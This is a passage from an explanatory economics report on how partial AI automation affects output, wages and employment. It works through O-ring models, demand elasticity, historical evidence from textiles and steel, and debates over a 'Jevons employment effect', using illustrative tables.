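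| METR, survey | Spring 2026 | Self-reported speed of technical workers | 0.33 | 3 times |

The Danish and Korean figures are low partly because they average over everything people do at work, including tasks they do without AI. They are also old by the standards of this technology. The best evidence for large savings is the most recent but also the most subjective.

None of these studies separates the time the machine replaced from the time people spent checking its output or doing the work better. Some developers in METR's second experiment said that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed when they used AI. If they wrote more tests because they had time to spare, part of the time saved went into a better product, and the measured times understate the saving.

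## What saved time does for the remaining tasks

When workers spend saved time on the same product, as a programmer does by writing extra tests, that time counts as extra attention (r) and the resulting gain in quality is the focus effect. Its size depends on how much the extra time improves the remaining tasks and how much the product's value depends on those tasks.

### Why one weak step matters so much

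The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 O-ring theory of production after the faulty rubber seal that led to the destruction of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. As Imas explains, Kremer's idea was that if a product needs many steps and each has to go well, the qualities of the steps multiply.

Suppose each case at the invented claims office takes ten steps, and staff get each step right 95 percent of the time. About 60 percent of cases will be error-free, which is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times. If staff got each step right 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of cases would be error-free. An improvement of about 4 percent at each step would therefore produce about 50 percent more error-free cases.

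Each step of a job is worth more when the others go well, since a well-argued settlement letter does little good if it goes to the wrong person. The economist David Autor applied this to automation in 2015, writing that when computers make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, "this increases the value of the remaining human links". *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the passage.

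### The model step by step

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to a single job and add the worker's limited time. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A job has n tasks, and the worker divides a fixed number of hours equally among them. Call the quality of each task 1. Output is all the qualities multiplied together, so it is also 1.
2. Machines take over k of the tasks and do each at quality q. If q is 0.8, the machine does the task 80 percent as well as the worker used to.
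3. The worker spreads the same hours over the remaining n − k tasks, so each gets n/(n − k) times as much time.
4. Quality rises in proportion to time, so each remaining task is now n/(n − k) times as good.

Multiplying the qualities of the machine's tasks and the worker's tasks gives the new output:

**Q = q^k × (n/(n − k))^(n − k)**

The worker handles as many cases as before, so Q here measures how good they are. Output rises if Q is greater than 1, which requires:

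**q > ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)**

Suppose machines take over five of a job's ten tasks. The worker then has twice as long for each of the other five and does each twice as well. If the machines are as good as the worker was, output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 times the old level. Output rises only if the machines are more than half as good as the worker was, because at exactly half, their five tasks multiply output by 1/32 and cancel the worker's gains.

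| Illustration: tasks automated, out of ten | Machine quality needed for output to rise | Output if machines are as good as the worker was |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 percent | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 44 percent | 12 times |
| 5 | 50 percent | 32 times |
| 6 | 54 percent | 39 times |
| 8 | 67 percent | 25 times |
| 9 | 77 percent | 10 times |

If a poor machine takes over one task in a ten-task job, it does limited damage, and the worker uses the saved time to improve the other nine. If it takes over nine tasks, its weaknesses multiply across all nine, and the worker has only one task left to improve.

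The gain peaks at six automated tasks because the worker eventually does the remaining tasks much better than the machine can. With eight tasks automated, the worker does each of the last two at five times the old quality, so output is 5 × 5 = 25. If a machine takes over one of them, the quality of the other rises from 5 to 10, but the newly automated task falls from 5 back to 1, so output drops to 10. In a job with many tasks, the peak comes when about 37 percent of them are left to the worker.

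Automating nine tasks out of ten is the case closest to Amodei's 90 percent, and it gives his tenfold gain if the machines are as good as the worker was. If they are 90 percent as good, output is only 3.9 times the old level, and at 80 percent it is 1.3 times. At 70 percent it falls to 0.4 times, so an employer would get much worse work from the same staff, even though each person had ten times as long for the remaining task.

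### When extra time helps less

The largest gains in the table are hard to believe. If doubling the time on a task doubled its quality, the claims office could have doubled the time on all ten tasks before any automation. It would have handled half as many cases, but each one 1,024 times as well.

Each extra hour spent on a task usually improves it less than the one before. To allow for this, let quality be proportional to time raised to a power b. The model above has b = 1. At b = 0.5, doubling the time makes a task 41 percent better, and at b = 0.1 only 7 percent better. The table shows output when machines are as good as the worker was, with the minimum machine quality in brackets.

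| Illustration: effect of extra time | 1 of 10 tasks automated | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (b = 1) | 2.6 times (39%) | 32 times (50%) | 10 times (77%) |
| Diminishing (b = 0.5) | 1.6 times (62%) | 5.7 times (71%) | 3.2 times (88%) |
| Strongly diminishing (b = 0.1) | 1.1 times (91%) | 1.4 times (93%) | 1.3 times (97%) |
| None (b = 0) | No change (100%) | No change (100%) | No change (100%) |

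If extra time does nothing for quality, there is no focus effect, and any machine worse than the worker lowers output.

For a job with ten tasks, b = 0.1 may be the most realistic of these values, because managers already decide how long staff should spend on a case. If 10 percent more time made a case more than 10 percent more valuable, and clients paid accordingly, the office would earn more by taking fewer cases and spending longer on each. A sensible manager would keep adding time until 10 percent more made a case only about 10 percent more valuable. With ten tasks, that happens when 10 percent more time on one task makes it about 1 percent better, which is what b = 0.1 means. The focus effect would then raise output by 10 to 40 percent in the scenarios shown.

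Some employers were not free to make this choice or had no reason to. A clinic that earns a fixed fee per visit gains little from longer visits, even if patients would benefit a lot. Its doctors could gain much more from extra time than the calculation suggests.

Employers can also use the saved time to handle more cases. With five of ten tasks automated, the office could handle twice as many cases at the old quality, or the same number 1.4 times as well if b is 0.1. It would take more cases if it could find the clients. With nine tasks automated, it could handle ten times as many cases, which is a larger gain than it would get from improving quality for any b below 1. The focus effect is therefore a weak reason to expect a tenfold gain from 90 percent automation. It matters more when many tasks remain or new clients are hard to find.

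The gains also depend on the qualities of the tasks multiplying together. In many jobs, a badly done task spoils only part of the result. A report with poor charts, for example, can still be useful. If the qualities added up instead, automating five tasks would multiply output by 1.5 rather than 32, even with b = 1 and machines as good as the worker was.

The gain in quality is often limited too. Suppose machines take over five of the ten steps at the office where staff get each step right 95 percent of the time. If the machines are equally accurate and staff become perfect at the other five steps, the share of cases without errors rises from 60 to 77 percent, a relative gain of 29 percent. More staff time could not raise it further, because all the remaining errors would come from the machines.

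### An experiment with supermarket cashiers

Gong and Png (2022), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, offer some of the most direct evidence that people do a task better when a machine takes over another. They ran a field experiment in four supermarkets in Singapore. Cashiers at ordinary counters scanned and packed the goods and collected payment, while those at "scan-only" counters left payment to a machine that customers used themselves. Over 38 days in 2017 and 2018, store managers rotated cashiers between the two kinds of counter.

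Cashiers at scan-only counters don't take payment, so they would serve more customers per hour even if they worked no faster. Gong and Png therefore measured scanning speed. After adjusting for the day and hour, they found that the same cashiers scanned over 10 percent faster at scan-only counters than when they also took payment, and that the slower cashiers improved most.

Work on the remaining task seems to improve because workers spend less effort managing two tasks at once. At ordinary counters, cashiers who scanned 1 percent faster took about 0.66 percent longer to collect payment, so doing one task quickly seems to make the other harder. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, by contrast, work improves because each task gets more time.

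Automating one task can also reduce the time workers need for the others. If collecting payment had taken 30 percent of a cashier's time, automating it would cut human time per customer to 0.70 of its original level. If cashiers also did their remaining tasks 10 percent faster, it would fall to about 0.64. In the formula, r would be negative, at about −0.06, because the remaining tasks would take less time.

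Gong and Png measured speed, not quality, and the tasks were simple and repetitive, so their result is only a rough guide to office work. They also couldn't completely rule out that customers behaved differently at the two kinds of counter. Still, a gain of about 10 percent is closer to the lower rows of the table above than to the first row.

### What people choose to do with the time

Gans and Goldfarb assume that workers spread saved time in the way that raises output most, but workers may prefer to spend it on tasks they like. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) studies jobs where workers voluntarily spend unpaid time on productive tasks they enjoy. An employer can pay for a minimum number of hours on each task, but this doesn't stop workers from adding more. For example, a programmer might keep polishing code that already works and neglect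 the documentation.

In Gans's model, employers have another reason to automate an enjoyable task, because automating it stops workers from spending too long on it. Two jobs with the same automated tasks, the same AI and the same payroll records can also differ in how many hours people actually work and what they do in those hours. Paying a salary for the whole job can remove the distortion caused by paying by the hour for each task.

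### Why firms may automate several tasks at once

Every task a machine takes over leaves the worker more time for the others. Gans and Goldfarb show that the value of automating one task therefore depends on which others the firm automates. A firm may have to automate several tasks together for automating any of them to be worthwhile, so automation can happen in jumps even if machines improve smoothly.

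To illustrate, take the ten-task job with b = 0.5, and suppose the machine for each task costs half as much as the job's entire old output was worth. The worker's pay stays the same. If machines are 89 percent as good as the worker was, no number of them pays for itself. At 90 percent, the figures are:

| Illustration: tasks automated | Output | Cost of machines | Output minus machine cost |
|---|---|---|---|
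| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |

An improvement of one percentage point takes the firm from no automated tasks to three. A manager who tested the machines one at a time would reject them all, even though using three together would be profitable.

Demirer and colleagues also predict jumps, but their reason is that people have fewer results to check when AI does several consecutive steps. They find that AI tends to do neighbouring steps, but this fits both explanations, so it can't be used to tell which one applies.

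*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, gives a third reason. Doing a task can make people better at related ones, as when a lawyer who reads a contract closely negotiates it better. Automating the first few tasks in a related group may add little or no output, because people keep doing some of the automatable tasks to stay good at the others. Automating the rest of the group adds more, because using the machines fully then becomes efficient.

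Losing this kind of learning also works against the focus effect. The lawyer who has AI read the contract has more time to negotiate but knows the contract less well. Gans and Goldfarb's formula includes only the benefit of the extra time.

### Higher pay and more jobs

According to Gans and Goldfarb, labour income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because automation increases the value of the bottleneck tasks that people still do. For example, a good decision on a disputed claim is worth more when the rest of the case is handled well, and so is a worker who can make that decision. Whether employers share this gain with workers depends partly on how many other people could do the remaining tasks.

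Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common exposure scores overstate job losses when the quality of one task affects the value of the others. These scores add up each task's exposure as if the tasks were independent. In the model, a worker who hands half of the tasks to machines is still employed and may produce more than before. But if the tasks are largely independent, adding up their exposure is a better approximation, and the model gives less reason for optimism.

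The model describes what happens to workers who keep their jobs, but it doesn't determine how many do. Suppose automation makes each of the claims office's 100 workers 1.4 times as productive, counting better work on each case as more output. If clients want only 12 percent more of that output, the office needs 1.12/1.4 = 0.8 times as many workers, so 20 lose their jobs. Even if the other 80 got a 15 percent raise, the total wage bill would fall by 8 percent.

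### Evidence from firms that adopted AI before 2023

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested whether moving time to other tasks protects employment. If it does, a job whose exposure is concentrated in a few tasks should lose less employment than a job with the same average exposure spread over more tasks, because workers in the first job can move their time to more unaffected tasks. Their model, unlike Gans and Goldfarb's basic model, has diminishing returns to time spent on each task.

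The data are résumés and job postings collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. The sample is limited to publicly traded companies and includes about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million postings. The postings run from 2010 to 2023, and the main employment analysis covers 2014 to 2023.

To find out what each firm used AI for, they searched the résumés of employees who developed or adapted it. A language model extracted more than a million uses, such as forecasting fraud at a bank, from about 500,000 positions. They then compared each use with the descriptions of roughly 20,000 O\*NET tasks and counted the tasks in the closest 5 percent of matches as exposed. From these, they calculated each occupation's average exposure at each firm and how concentrated that exposure was. Telemarketers and sales managers, for example, had similar average exposure to AI that automates customer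 service, but the sales managers' exposure was more concentrated.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be misleading, because adopters tend to be large, productive firms that would have grown at a different rate anyway. Hampole and colleagues needed an instrument, something that made AI easier to adopt for reasons unrelated to a firm's prospects, and used the universities from which each firm hired in 2005 to 2009. For example, BNY Mellon and State Street are similar banks, but BNY Mellon hired mostly in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, and State Street in New England. If graduates of one bank's usual universities later went into AI work more often, that bank could find AI staff more easily. Firms may also aim AI at jobs that are hard to fill, so the researchers predicted each occupation's exposure from how other firms used AI.

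Hampole and colleagues' original version, published in February 2025, used a different instrument, based on which firms hired from one another. The main results barely changed in the September revision. A standard deviation in the table measures the typical spread between jobs or, in the last row, between tasks.

| Effect of a one-standard-deviation increase | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
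| Average exposure: occupation's share of the firm's employment | Falls about 14 percent | Falls about 14.5 percent |
| Uneven exposure across tasks, at the same average: occupation's share of the firm's employment | Rises about 8 percent | Rises about 7.5 percent |
| Exposure of a single task: demand for related skills in job postings | Falls 4.5 percent | Falls about 2 percent |

The first version calls the unevenness "dispersion" and the revision calls it "concentration". The revision gives employment changes over five years as percentages of an occupation's share of a firm's staff, so a 14.5 percent fall would take an occupation from 10 percent of staff to about 8.6 percent. Jobs with high average exposure also tend to have concentrated exposure (correlation 0.67), so the two effects often partly offset each other. A job one standard deviation higher on both would lose roughly 7 percent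 of its share.

The protective effect of concentration is less certain than the loss from average exposure, because its estimated size depends heavily on the statistical method. Hampole and colleagues estimate that concentration raises employment by 7.5 to 9.1 percent with the instrument, but by only 1.3 to 1.9 percent without it. They estimate that average exposure lowers employment by 10.4 to 15.6 percent with the instrument and by 5.7 to 8.7 percent without it. They attribute the gaps to measurement error, which is plausible because many firms have only a few recorded uses of AI. All the estimates have the predicted sign, and they stay significant when the sample excludes high-tech industries and the universities and firms with the most AI workers.

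One standard deviation more AI adoption also raised a firm's employment growth by 6.8 percentage points over five years and its revenue growth by 9.7 points. This growth offset much of the loss in exposed occupations. Within firms, jobs near the 90th percentile of pay lost about 2.8 percent of employment from average exposure alone, and about 1.5 percent once the concentration of exposure was included. With firm growth included as well, the best-paid jobs gained around 3 percent relative to other jobs.

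The net effects differed across occupations. Business and financial jobs lost 2.2 percent, while legal jobs gained 7.6 percent because early AI rarely did legal tasks and the firms employing lawyers grew. Food preparation jobs lost 4.6 percent, mostly because their employers seldom adopted AI and grew more slowly than firms that did.

All of these are relative changes that add up to zero across the sample, so they can't show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. Adopting firms may have grown partly by taking business from competitors. The résumés over-represent professional workers, and the occupation estimates leave out computer and mathematical jobs. Most importantly, the data end in 2023 and largely exclude generative AI. A system that can write, program and analyse data may affect most of an office worker's tasks at once. The worker would then have fewer tasks to move to than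 with the fraud detectors and sales forecasts of the 2010s.

In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026) also tracked pay, linking a US Census Bureau survey of firms to workers' tax records to study firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022. Wages grew 2 to 3 percent faster for workers in the most exposed tenth than for their less exposed colleagues, and the exposed workers were no more likely to have earnings low enough to suggest a layoff. At firms that were cutting staff, however, exposed workers' relative wage growth was about 6 to 7 percentage points lower two years after adoption. Of the firms that used AI, 83 percent reported no effect on the size of their workforce, 10 percent reported an increase and 6 percent reported a decrease.

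## From lower cost to higher sales

When a product takes less human time to make, it costs less to produce. If sellers then cut their prices, people buy more, and the extra sales can save some of the jobs that automation would otherwise remove, or even create new ones. How much more people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e.

### When labour is the whole cost

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives a rule for the simplest case, an industry in which labour is the only cost and competition keeps the price equal to that cost. Suppose machines halve the human time needed for a yard of cloth, and e is 2:

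1. Labour is the only cost, so the cost of a yard halves.
2. Competing mills cut their prices to match, so the price halves too.
3. Buyers take four times as much cloth. (The elasticity applies to each successive one percent cut and the effects compound, so sales are the relative price raised to the power −e, here 0.5^(−2) = 4.)
4. The mills make four times as many yards with half the time per yard, so they employ twice as many people.

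The price falls to h, so N = h × h^(−e) = h^(1−e). If e is 1, halving the price doubles sales, and employment stays the same. If e is 0.5, the same price cut raises sales by only 41 percent, and employment falls by 29 percent. Employment rises if e is above 1, which economists call elastic demand, and falls if e is below 1.

Under this rule, the amount of automation affects the size of the change in employment but not its direction. Bessen concludes that where demand is elastic and people still do part of the work, faster technical change creates jobs faster.

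### When labour is only part of the cost

Most products have costs beyond the labour of a single job. Suppose each case at the invented claims office costs $2,000, of which $1,000 pays for 20 hours of staff time and the rest pays for doctors' reports, the building and everything else. The job's cost share, L, is then 0.5. If software takes over half of the staff's work, the labour cost falls to $500 and the total to $1,500. Halving the staff's time therefore cuts the cost of a case by only 25 percent.

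The new cost per unit relative to the old one is:

**c = 1 − L(1 − h) + L × s × m**

- L(1 − h) is the saving on labour. It includes any checking time and extra attention, because both are part of h.
- L × s × m is what the machine costs. The variable m is the machine's cost relative to the labour it replaces, so m = 0.2 means that the office pays $20 for software that does $100 worth of staff work.

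If sellers pass on the whole saving, the price also falls to c, sales rise to c^(−e), and headcount is:

**N = h × c^(−e)**

The next table applies this to the claims office, assuming a generous elasticity of 3, fixed wages, free software, and no time spent on checking or extra attention.

| Illustration: automated share (s) | Cost of a case | Output (Q) | Headcount (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | 1 | 1 |
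| 10 percent | $1,900 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 50 percent | $1,500 | 2.4 | 1.19 |
| 75 percent | $1,250 | 4.1 | 1.02 |
| 90 percent | $1,100 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| 99 percent | $1,010 | 7.8 | 0.08 |

Automating half of the work raises employment by 19 percent, and automating three-quarters leaves it almost unchanged. Automating 90 percent lets the office handle six times as many cases, but 40 of its 100 people lose their jobs.

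This is because the cost of a case can't fall below the $1,000 spent on things other than staff labour. Going from 75 to 90 percent automation cuts staff time per case by 60 percent, from 5 hours to 2, but it cuts the price by only 12 percent, from $1,250 to $1,100. Sales rise by 47 percent, far less than the 150 percent needed to keep everyone employed. In this example, employment peaks when machines do half of the work and falls back to its level before automation when they do about 76 percent.

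Setting N to 1 gives the break-even elasticity, at which employment stays the same:

**break-even e = ln h / ln c**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When labour is the only cost and machines are free, c equals h and the break-even elasticity is 1, as in Bessen's rule. This elasticity rises when the job accounts for less of the cost or when machines do more of the work.

| Illustration: break-even elasticity | 10 percent automated | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
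|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is the whole cost (L = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L = 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| L = 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| L = 0.2 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 11.6 |

For small amounts of automation, the break-even elasticity is roughly 1/L. If a job makes up a fifth of a product's cost, the elasticity must therefore be above 5 for any amount of automation to increase employment in that job, because even a large saving on it barely changes the price.

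This weakens Bessen's conclusion about speed. With L at 0.5 and e at 3, demand for the product is highly elastic throughout, but employment rises only until half the work is automated, then falls. An occupation that grew while software took over a third of its work could shrink when software takes over most of the rest, even if customers respond to prices as before.

### Machine costs, profits and pay

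The claims office got its software free and passed all the savings on to clients. The table below changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which changes two. L stays at 0.5 and e at 3 throughout.

| Illustration: headcount (N) | 50 percent automated | 75 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 1.19 | 1.02 | 0.60 |
| Machines cost a fifth of the labour they replace (m = 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
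| Sellers pass on half of the saving | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Remaining workers' hourly pay rises 25 percent | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Checking takes a tenth of the old time (v = 0.1) | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| m = 0.2 and half of the saving passed on | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A firm saves money by buying software that costs a fifth of the labour it replaces, but that cost is enough to turn the 19 percent gain in employment at half automation into a small loss. If m were 1, the machine would cost as much as the people it replaced, the product's price wouldn't fall, and employment would fall by the full automated share. This is the extreme form of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a so-so technology.

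Checking time has the opposite effect at high levels of automation, where more of it raises employment. When machines do 90 percent of the work, an extra 2 hours of checking per case doubles the human time but raises the cost by only 9 percent, so the office employs 93 people instead of 60. Better AI that needed less checking would remove the added jobs.

Even when firms have market power, prices fall by the same percentage as costs if the percentage markup stays the same. A firm that charges 50 percent more than its costs sells a $2,000 case for $3,000. If the cost falls 25 percent to $1,500, the same markup gives a price of $2,250, which is also 25 percent lower. Employment does worse if firms instead use the saving to widen their markups. A firm that has the software before its rivals can do this for a while, and one whose clients can't easily go elsewhere can do it for longer. Where a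 regulator or insurer sets the fee, the price may not change at all.

Over long periods, competition has led firms to pass on very large savings to customers. According to Bessen, output per hour in US cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold between 1810 and 2011, and inflation-adjusted prices fell by a factor of roughly 1,000. In steel, output per hour rose more than 100-fold from 1860 to 2011, and prices fell by a similar factor. These figures cover 150 to 200 years, so they don't help much in predicting how much of a saving a law firm or software company will pass on in the first five years.

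### Better work without a lower price

Automation can also raise sales by improving the product. Bessen mentions quality, customization and faster delivery, and Gans notes that a better service may attract people who used to go without it. If software let the claims office settle cases in two days instead of ten, and the faster service brought in 20 percent more clients at any given price, every headcount in the tables above would be 20 percent higher.

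When the improvement comes from extra human attention, it can raise employment in two ways, because each case takes more hours and clients may bring more cases. Suppose staff at the office with 90 percent automation spend 4 hours on each case instead of 2. The cost of a case rises from $1,100 to $1,200. If clients value the more careful work 9 percent more, they accept the higher price and still bring about 60,000 cases a year, so the office needs 120 people instead of 60.

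Clients may not value better quality that much. If extra time has strongly diminishing returns (b = 0.1 in the model of the focus effect), the result is only 7 percent better, so the office would do better to keep the 2 hours and charge less. With b = 0.5, the extra hours bring in much more than they cost. Better quality is therefore most likely to create jobs in services that used to be rushed.

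### How demand for cotton, steel and cars filled up

The best long-run evidence on how demand affects jobs in automating industries comes from *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017), which uses data spanning two centuries to study US cotton textiles, steel and cars. In all three industries, employment grew for decades while machines took over more and more of the work, then fell as automation continued.

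During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles increased nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth increased a hundredfold. If production grew as fast as consumption and working hours stayed the same, the industry needed about 3.3 times as many workers (100/30). But between 1958 and 2011, the number of US production workers making woven cotton and synthetic fabrics fell from over 300,000 to 16,000, and the number in primary steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports caused some of these losses, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

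Faster automation can't easily explain why employment in textiles and steel went from growth to decline, because productivity grew at similar rates while employment was rising in the nineteenth century and while it was falling in the late twentieth. Bessen's explanation is that people's need for the products was increasingly met. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothing, so when cloth became cheaper, people bought a second and a third. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and a further price cut led them to buy only some extra curtains and upholstery.

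The French engineer Jules Dupuit had described the underlying idea in 1844. People put a good to many uses and value some of them more than others, and at each price they buy only for the uses that are worth more than the price. Cheaper stone, for instance, goes into roads as well as walls. A small example shows how this changes the elasticity. Suppose cloth has 100 possible uses, with values spread evenly between $0 and $100, and labour is the whole cost:

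- At $80 a piece, people buy for 20 uses. If machines halve the labour and the price falls to $40, they buy for 60. Sales triple with half the time per piece, so employment rises by 50 percent.
- If machines halve the labour again, the price falls to $20 and people buy for 80 uses. Sales rise by only a third, so employment falls by a third.

Bessen shows that for several common distributions of values, including the bell-shaped normal distribution, the elasticity is also above 1 at high enough prices and below 1 at low enough prices. He assumed one such distribution, the lognormal, fitted it to consumption per person in each industry, and obtained what he calls very rough estimates of the elasticity at the start and end of the data.

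| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The fitted curves explain over 98 percent of the variation in consumption, and employment calculated from them closely follows the actual rise and fall. This close fit is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, since consumption and productivity both grew for most of the period and many smooth curves would fit. The values at either end also depend on the assumed distribution. Rising incomes could also explain growing sales, but Bessen points out that US output per person rose only thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, a small change compared with the fall in the price of cloth.

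The right threshold for these elasticities is 1, not a value from the break-even table for L = 0.5. Bessen's model treats labour as the only cost, and in the shorter article he describes the estimates as the response of demand to labour productivity. That response already reflects how much of the cost was labour and how much of the saving reached buyers.

The history also suggests that the constant elasticity of 3 in the claims office is optimistic. If demand starts at that elasticity but follows a straight line, as in the example with 100 uses, employment peaks only 4 percent above its original level, when machines do a sixth of the work. It falls below the original level once machines do more than a third. At 50 percent automation, employment is 12 percent lower than at the start, compared with 19 percent higher under constant elasticity. At 90 percent automation, it is 76 percent lower.

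Bessen expects jobs to grow where AI serves large unmet needs and to disappear where people already have most of what they want. He limits this forecast to ten or twenty years, partly because rapid cost cuts in services such as finance and health could satisfy demand there too. With cotton, people took more than a century to go from owning one set of clothing to having full closets. If AI halves the cost of a service within a few years, its market could go through the same change while people who trained for the growing occupation are still early in their careers.

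Studies of more recent technology fit the idea that industries differ. Bessen cites research that found information technology raised employment in many industries and reduced it in others. The robot studies he lists found either job growth at the firms that adopted robots or no effect on employment, except for one that found a negative effect.

### Jevons and the "Jevons employment effect"

In *The Coal Question*, the 1865 book behind the Jevons paradox, Jevons reasoned from labour to coal, the reverse of how people usually apply the paradox to AI. He observed that new machinery "throws labourers out of employment for the moment", but that cheaper products then sell so well that employment eventually grows. He believed that many seamstresses, for example, earned more because of the sewing machine. He then argued that the same principle applied even more strongly to coal.

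His calculation has the same form as N = Q × h, with tons of coal in place of people. The coal an industry uses is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each burns. In Scotland, ironmakers cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third of its earlier level, and their total coal use rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. Lower fuel costs were probably only part of the reason, since railways were using huge amounts of iron and Scottish works could also take customers from ironmakers elsewhere.

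Jevons allowed for exceptions that his modern followers often leave out. He thought that households could burn less coal without using the savings elsewhere. He also conceded that total use might not grow "within a single branch" of industry, but argued that progress in one branch would stimulate others, which would burn more coal. That was enough for his argument about total coal use because a ton of coal can go to any furnace, but a claims handler whose office shrinks while other industries grow has to find a different kind of work.

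Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist whose argument Amodei recalled, applied the paradox to professional work in a note published by Apollo (2026) on 28 April. He argued that when AI makes legal, consulting and financial services cheaper, the market expands and "the total number of firms and workers in the field grows". He named this the "Jevons employment effect" and concluded that AI will increase both productivity and employment.

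The note doesn't estimate how strongly clients respond to lower prices, and Slok labels its chart of the effect an illustration. Lichtenberg argues that if AI makes a lawyer ten times as productive, legal services become cheaper, people use more of them, and there is work for more lawyers. But legal services can become cheaper and people can use more of them without creating work for more lawyers. If lawyers' labour is half the cost of a case, a tenfold gain in productivity lowers the price by at most 45 percent. Sales would have to grow more than tenfold to increase the number of lawyers, which requires a price elasticity of demand above 3.9.

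Slok cited falling unemployment among young workers and a record rate of new business creation by Americans. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, reports that unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds fell from 9.2 percent in September 2025 to 5.6 percent in March 2026. Slok attributes the drop to graduates starting their own companies, but Angelo objects that this is different from law and accounting firms hiring more people. Slok's evidence also doesn't cover prices. Supporting the Jevons argument would require evidence that fees are falling and that the volume of legal or accounting work is rising enough to more than offset the time saved.

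Angelo raises a further problem, using accounting software as an example. The software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry as a whole grew, and the new work went to a smaller number of highly qualified accountants. An economist who measured employment in the whole industry could find a Jevons effect even though the bookkeepers did not benefit from it.

Fortune (2026) reports that by June, Slok was citing payroll data for the stronger claim that "there is zero evidence of job losses because of AI". He also credited the AI spending boom with creating jobs. That spending does create jobs building data centres, but those jobs don't depend on whether clients buy more legal advice when it gets cheaper.

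The paradox clearly applies to AI itself. Slok (2026), in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*, notes that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge, has fallen more than 90 percent since 2023, while total spending on language models has roughly doubled since late 2025. Companies use the cheaper tokens to run more AI agents and automate more work. Here AI is the equivalent of coal, and the number of people employed could rise, fall or stay the same as its use grows. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the paradox can be expected to raise demand for an occupation only if demand for its work is elastic and technology can't easily replace its workers.

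Sales may also grow too slowly to prevent layoffs, because customers need time to discover new uses for a cheaper service and firms need time to expand. If layoffs come in the first year and new customers in the fifth, a high long-run elasticity of demand won't help people in the years between. Amodei himself warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in unusual ways.

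### Whether the technology or the demand decides

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue for building "pro-worker" AI, which makes people's expertise more valuable by extending what they can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, replies that a tool's effect on workers depends on the economy around it. Automating tasks can increase employment if people buy much more of the product, and a technology can reduce employment without automating anything.

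His example of the latter is fertilizer, which makes farm workers more productive without taking over any of their tasks. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. In a hypothetical case, if fertilizer doubled the harvest per worker and people bought 10 percent more food, farm employment would fall by 45 percent.

Tadepalli also discusses a search tool that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson offer as an example of pro-worker AI. It helps US patent examiners find earlier inventions. The tool could make examiners' judgement more valuable, but the three economists acknowledge that the patent office could instead use the time saved to hire fewer examiners. Tadepalli considers this too weak a basis for deciding which AI research a government should fund, and prefers policies that share the gains with workers directly.

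*Displacement Is Endogenous* (October 2026) supports the importance of demand. It simulates a labour market in which AI workers and people compete for the same positions. AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points with an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4, and by 0.3 points with an elasticity of 8, the last too small to distinguish from zero. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in every case. Firms put AI into new positions when they could grow and used it in place of people when they couldn't.

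Even at the low elasticity, reduced hiring eliminated more jobs in the simulation (13.0 per run) than layoffs did (8.6). An occupation can therefore shrink considerably without many layoffs, and the people who lose out may be applicants who never appear in layoff statistics.

Tadepalli is right that nobody can call a tool good for workers without knowing the demand for what they make. But he goes too far when he writes that AI's impact on labour is a property of the economy and not of AI. In the claims office, with the same clients and the same elasticity, employment rose 19 percent when software did half of the work and fell 40 percent when it did nine-tenths. The technology determines h, and if h reaches zero, higher demand creates no jobs. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson could reasonably answer that when a tool leaves people more of the work, higher demand can at least help them.

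### OpenAI's attempt to include demand

In April 2026, OpenAI published a classification of US jobs that takes demand into account. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, covers more than 900 occupations, which make up 99.7 percent of US employment, and combines three measures:

- Exposure is the share of working time that people in the occupation spend on tasks AI could affect, based on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
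- Human necessity is whether the job needs a person for physical work, for a relationship such as teaching, or because someone has to hold a licence or take responsibility.
- Demand elasticity is the price elasticity of demand for the occupation's output.

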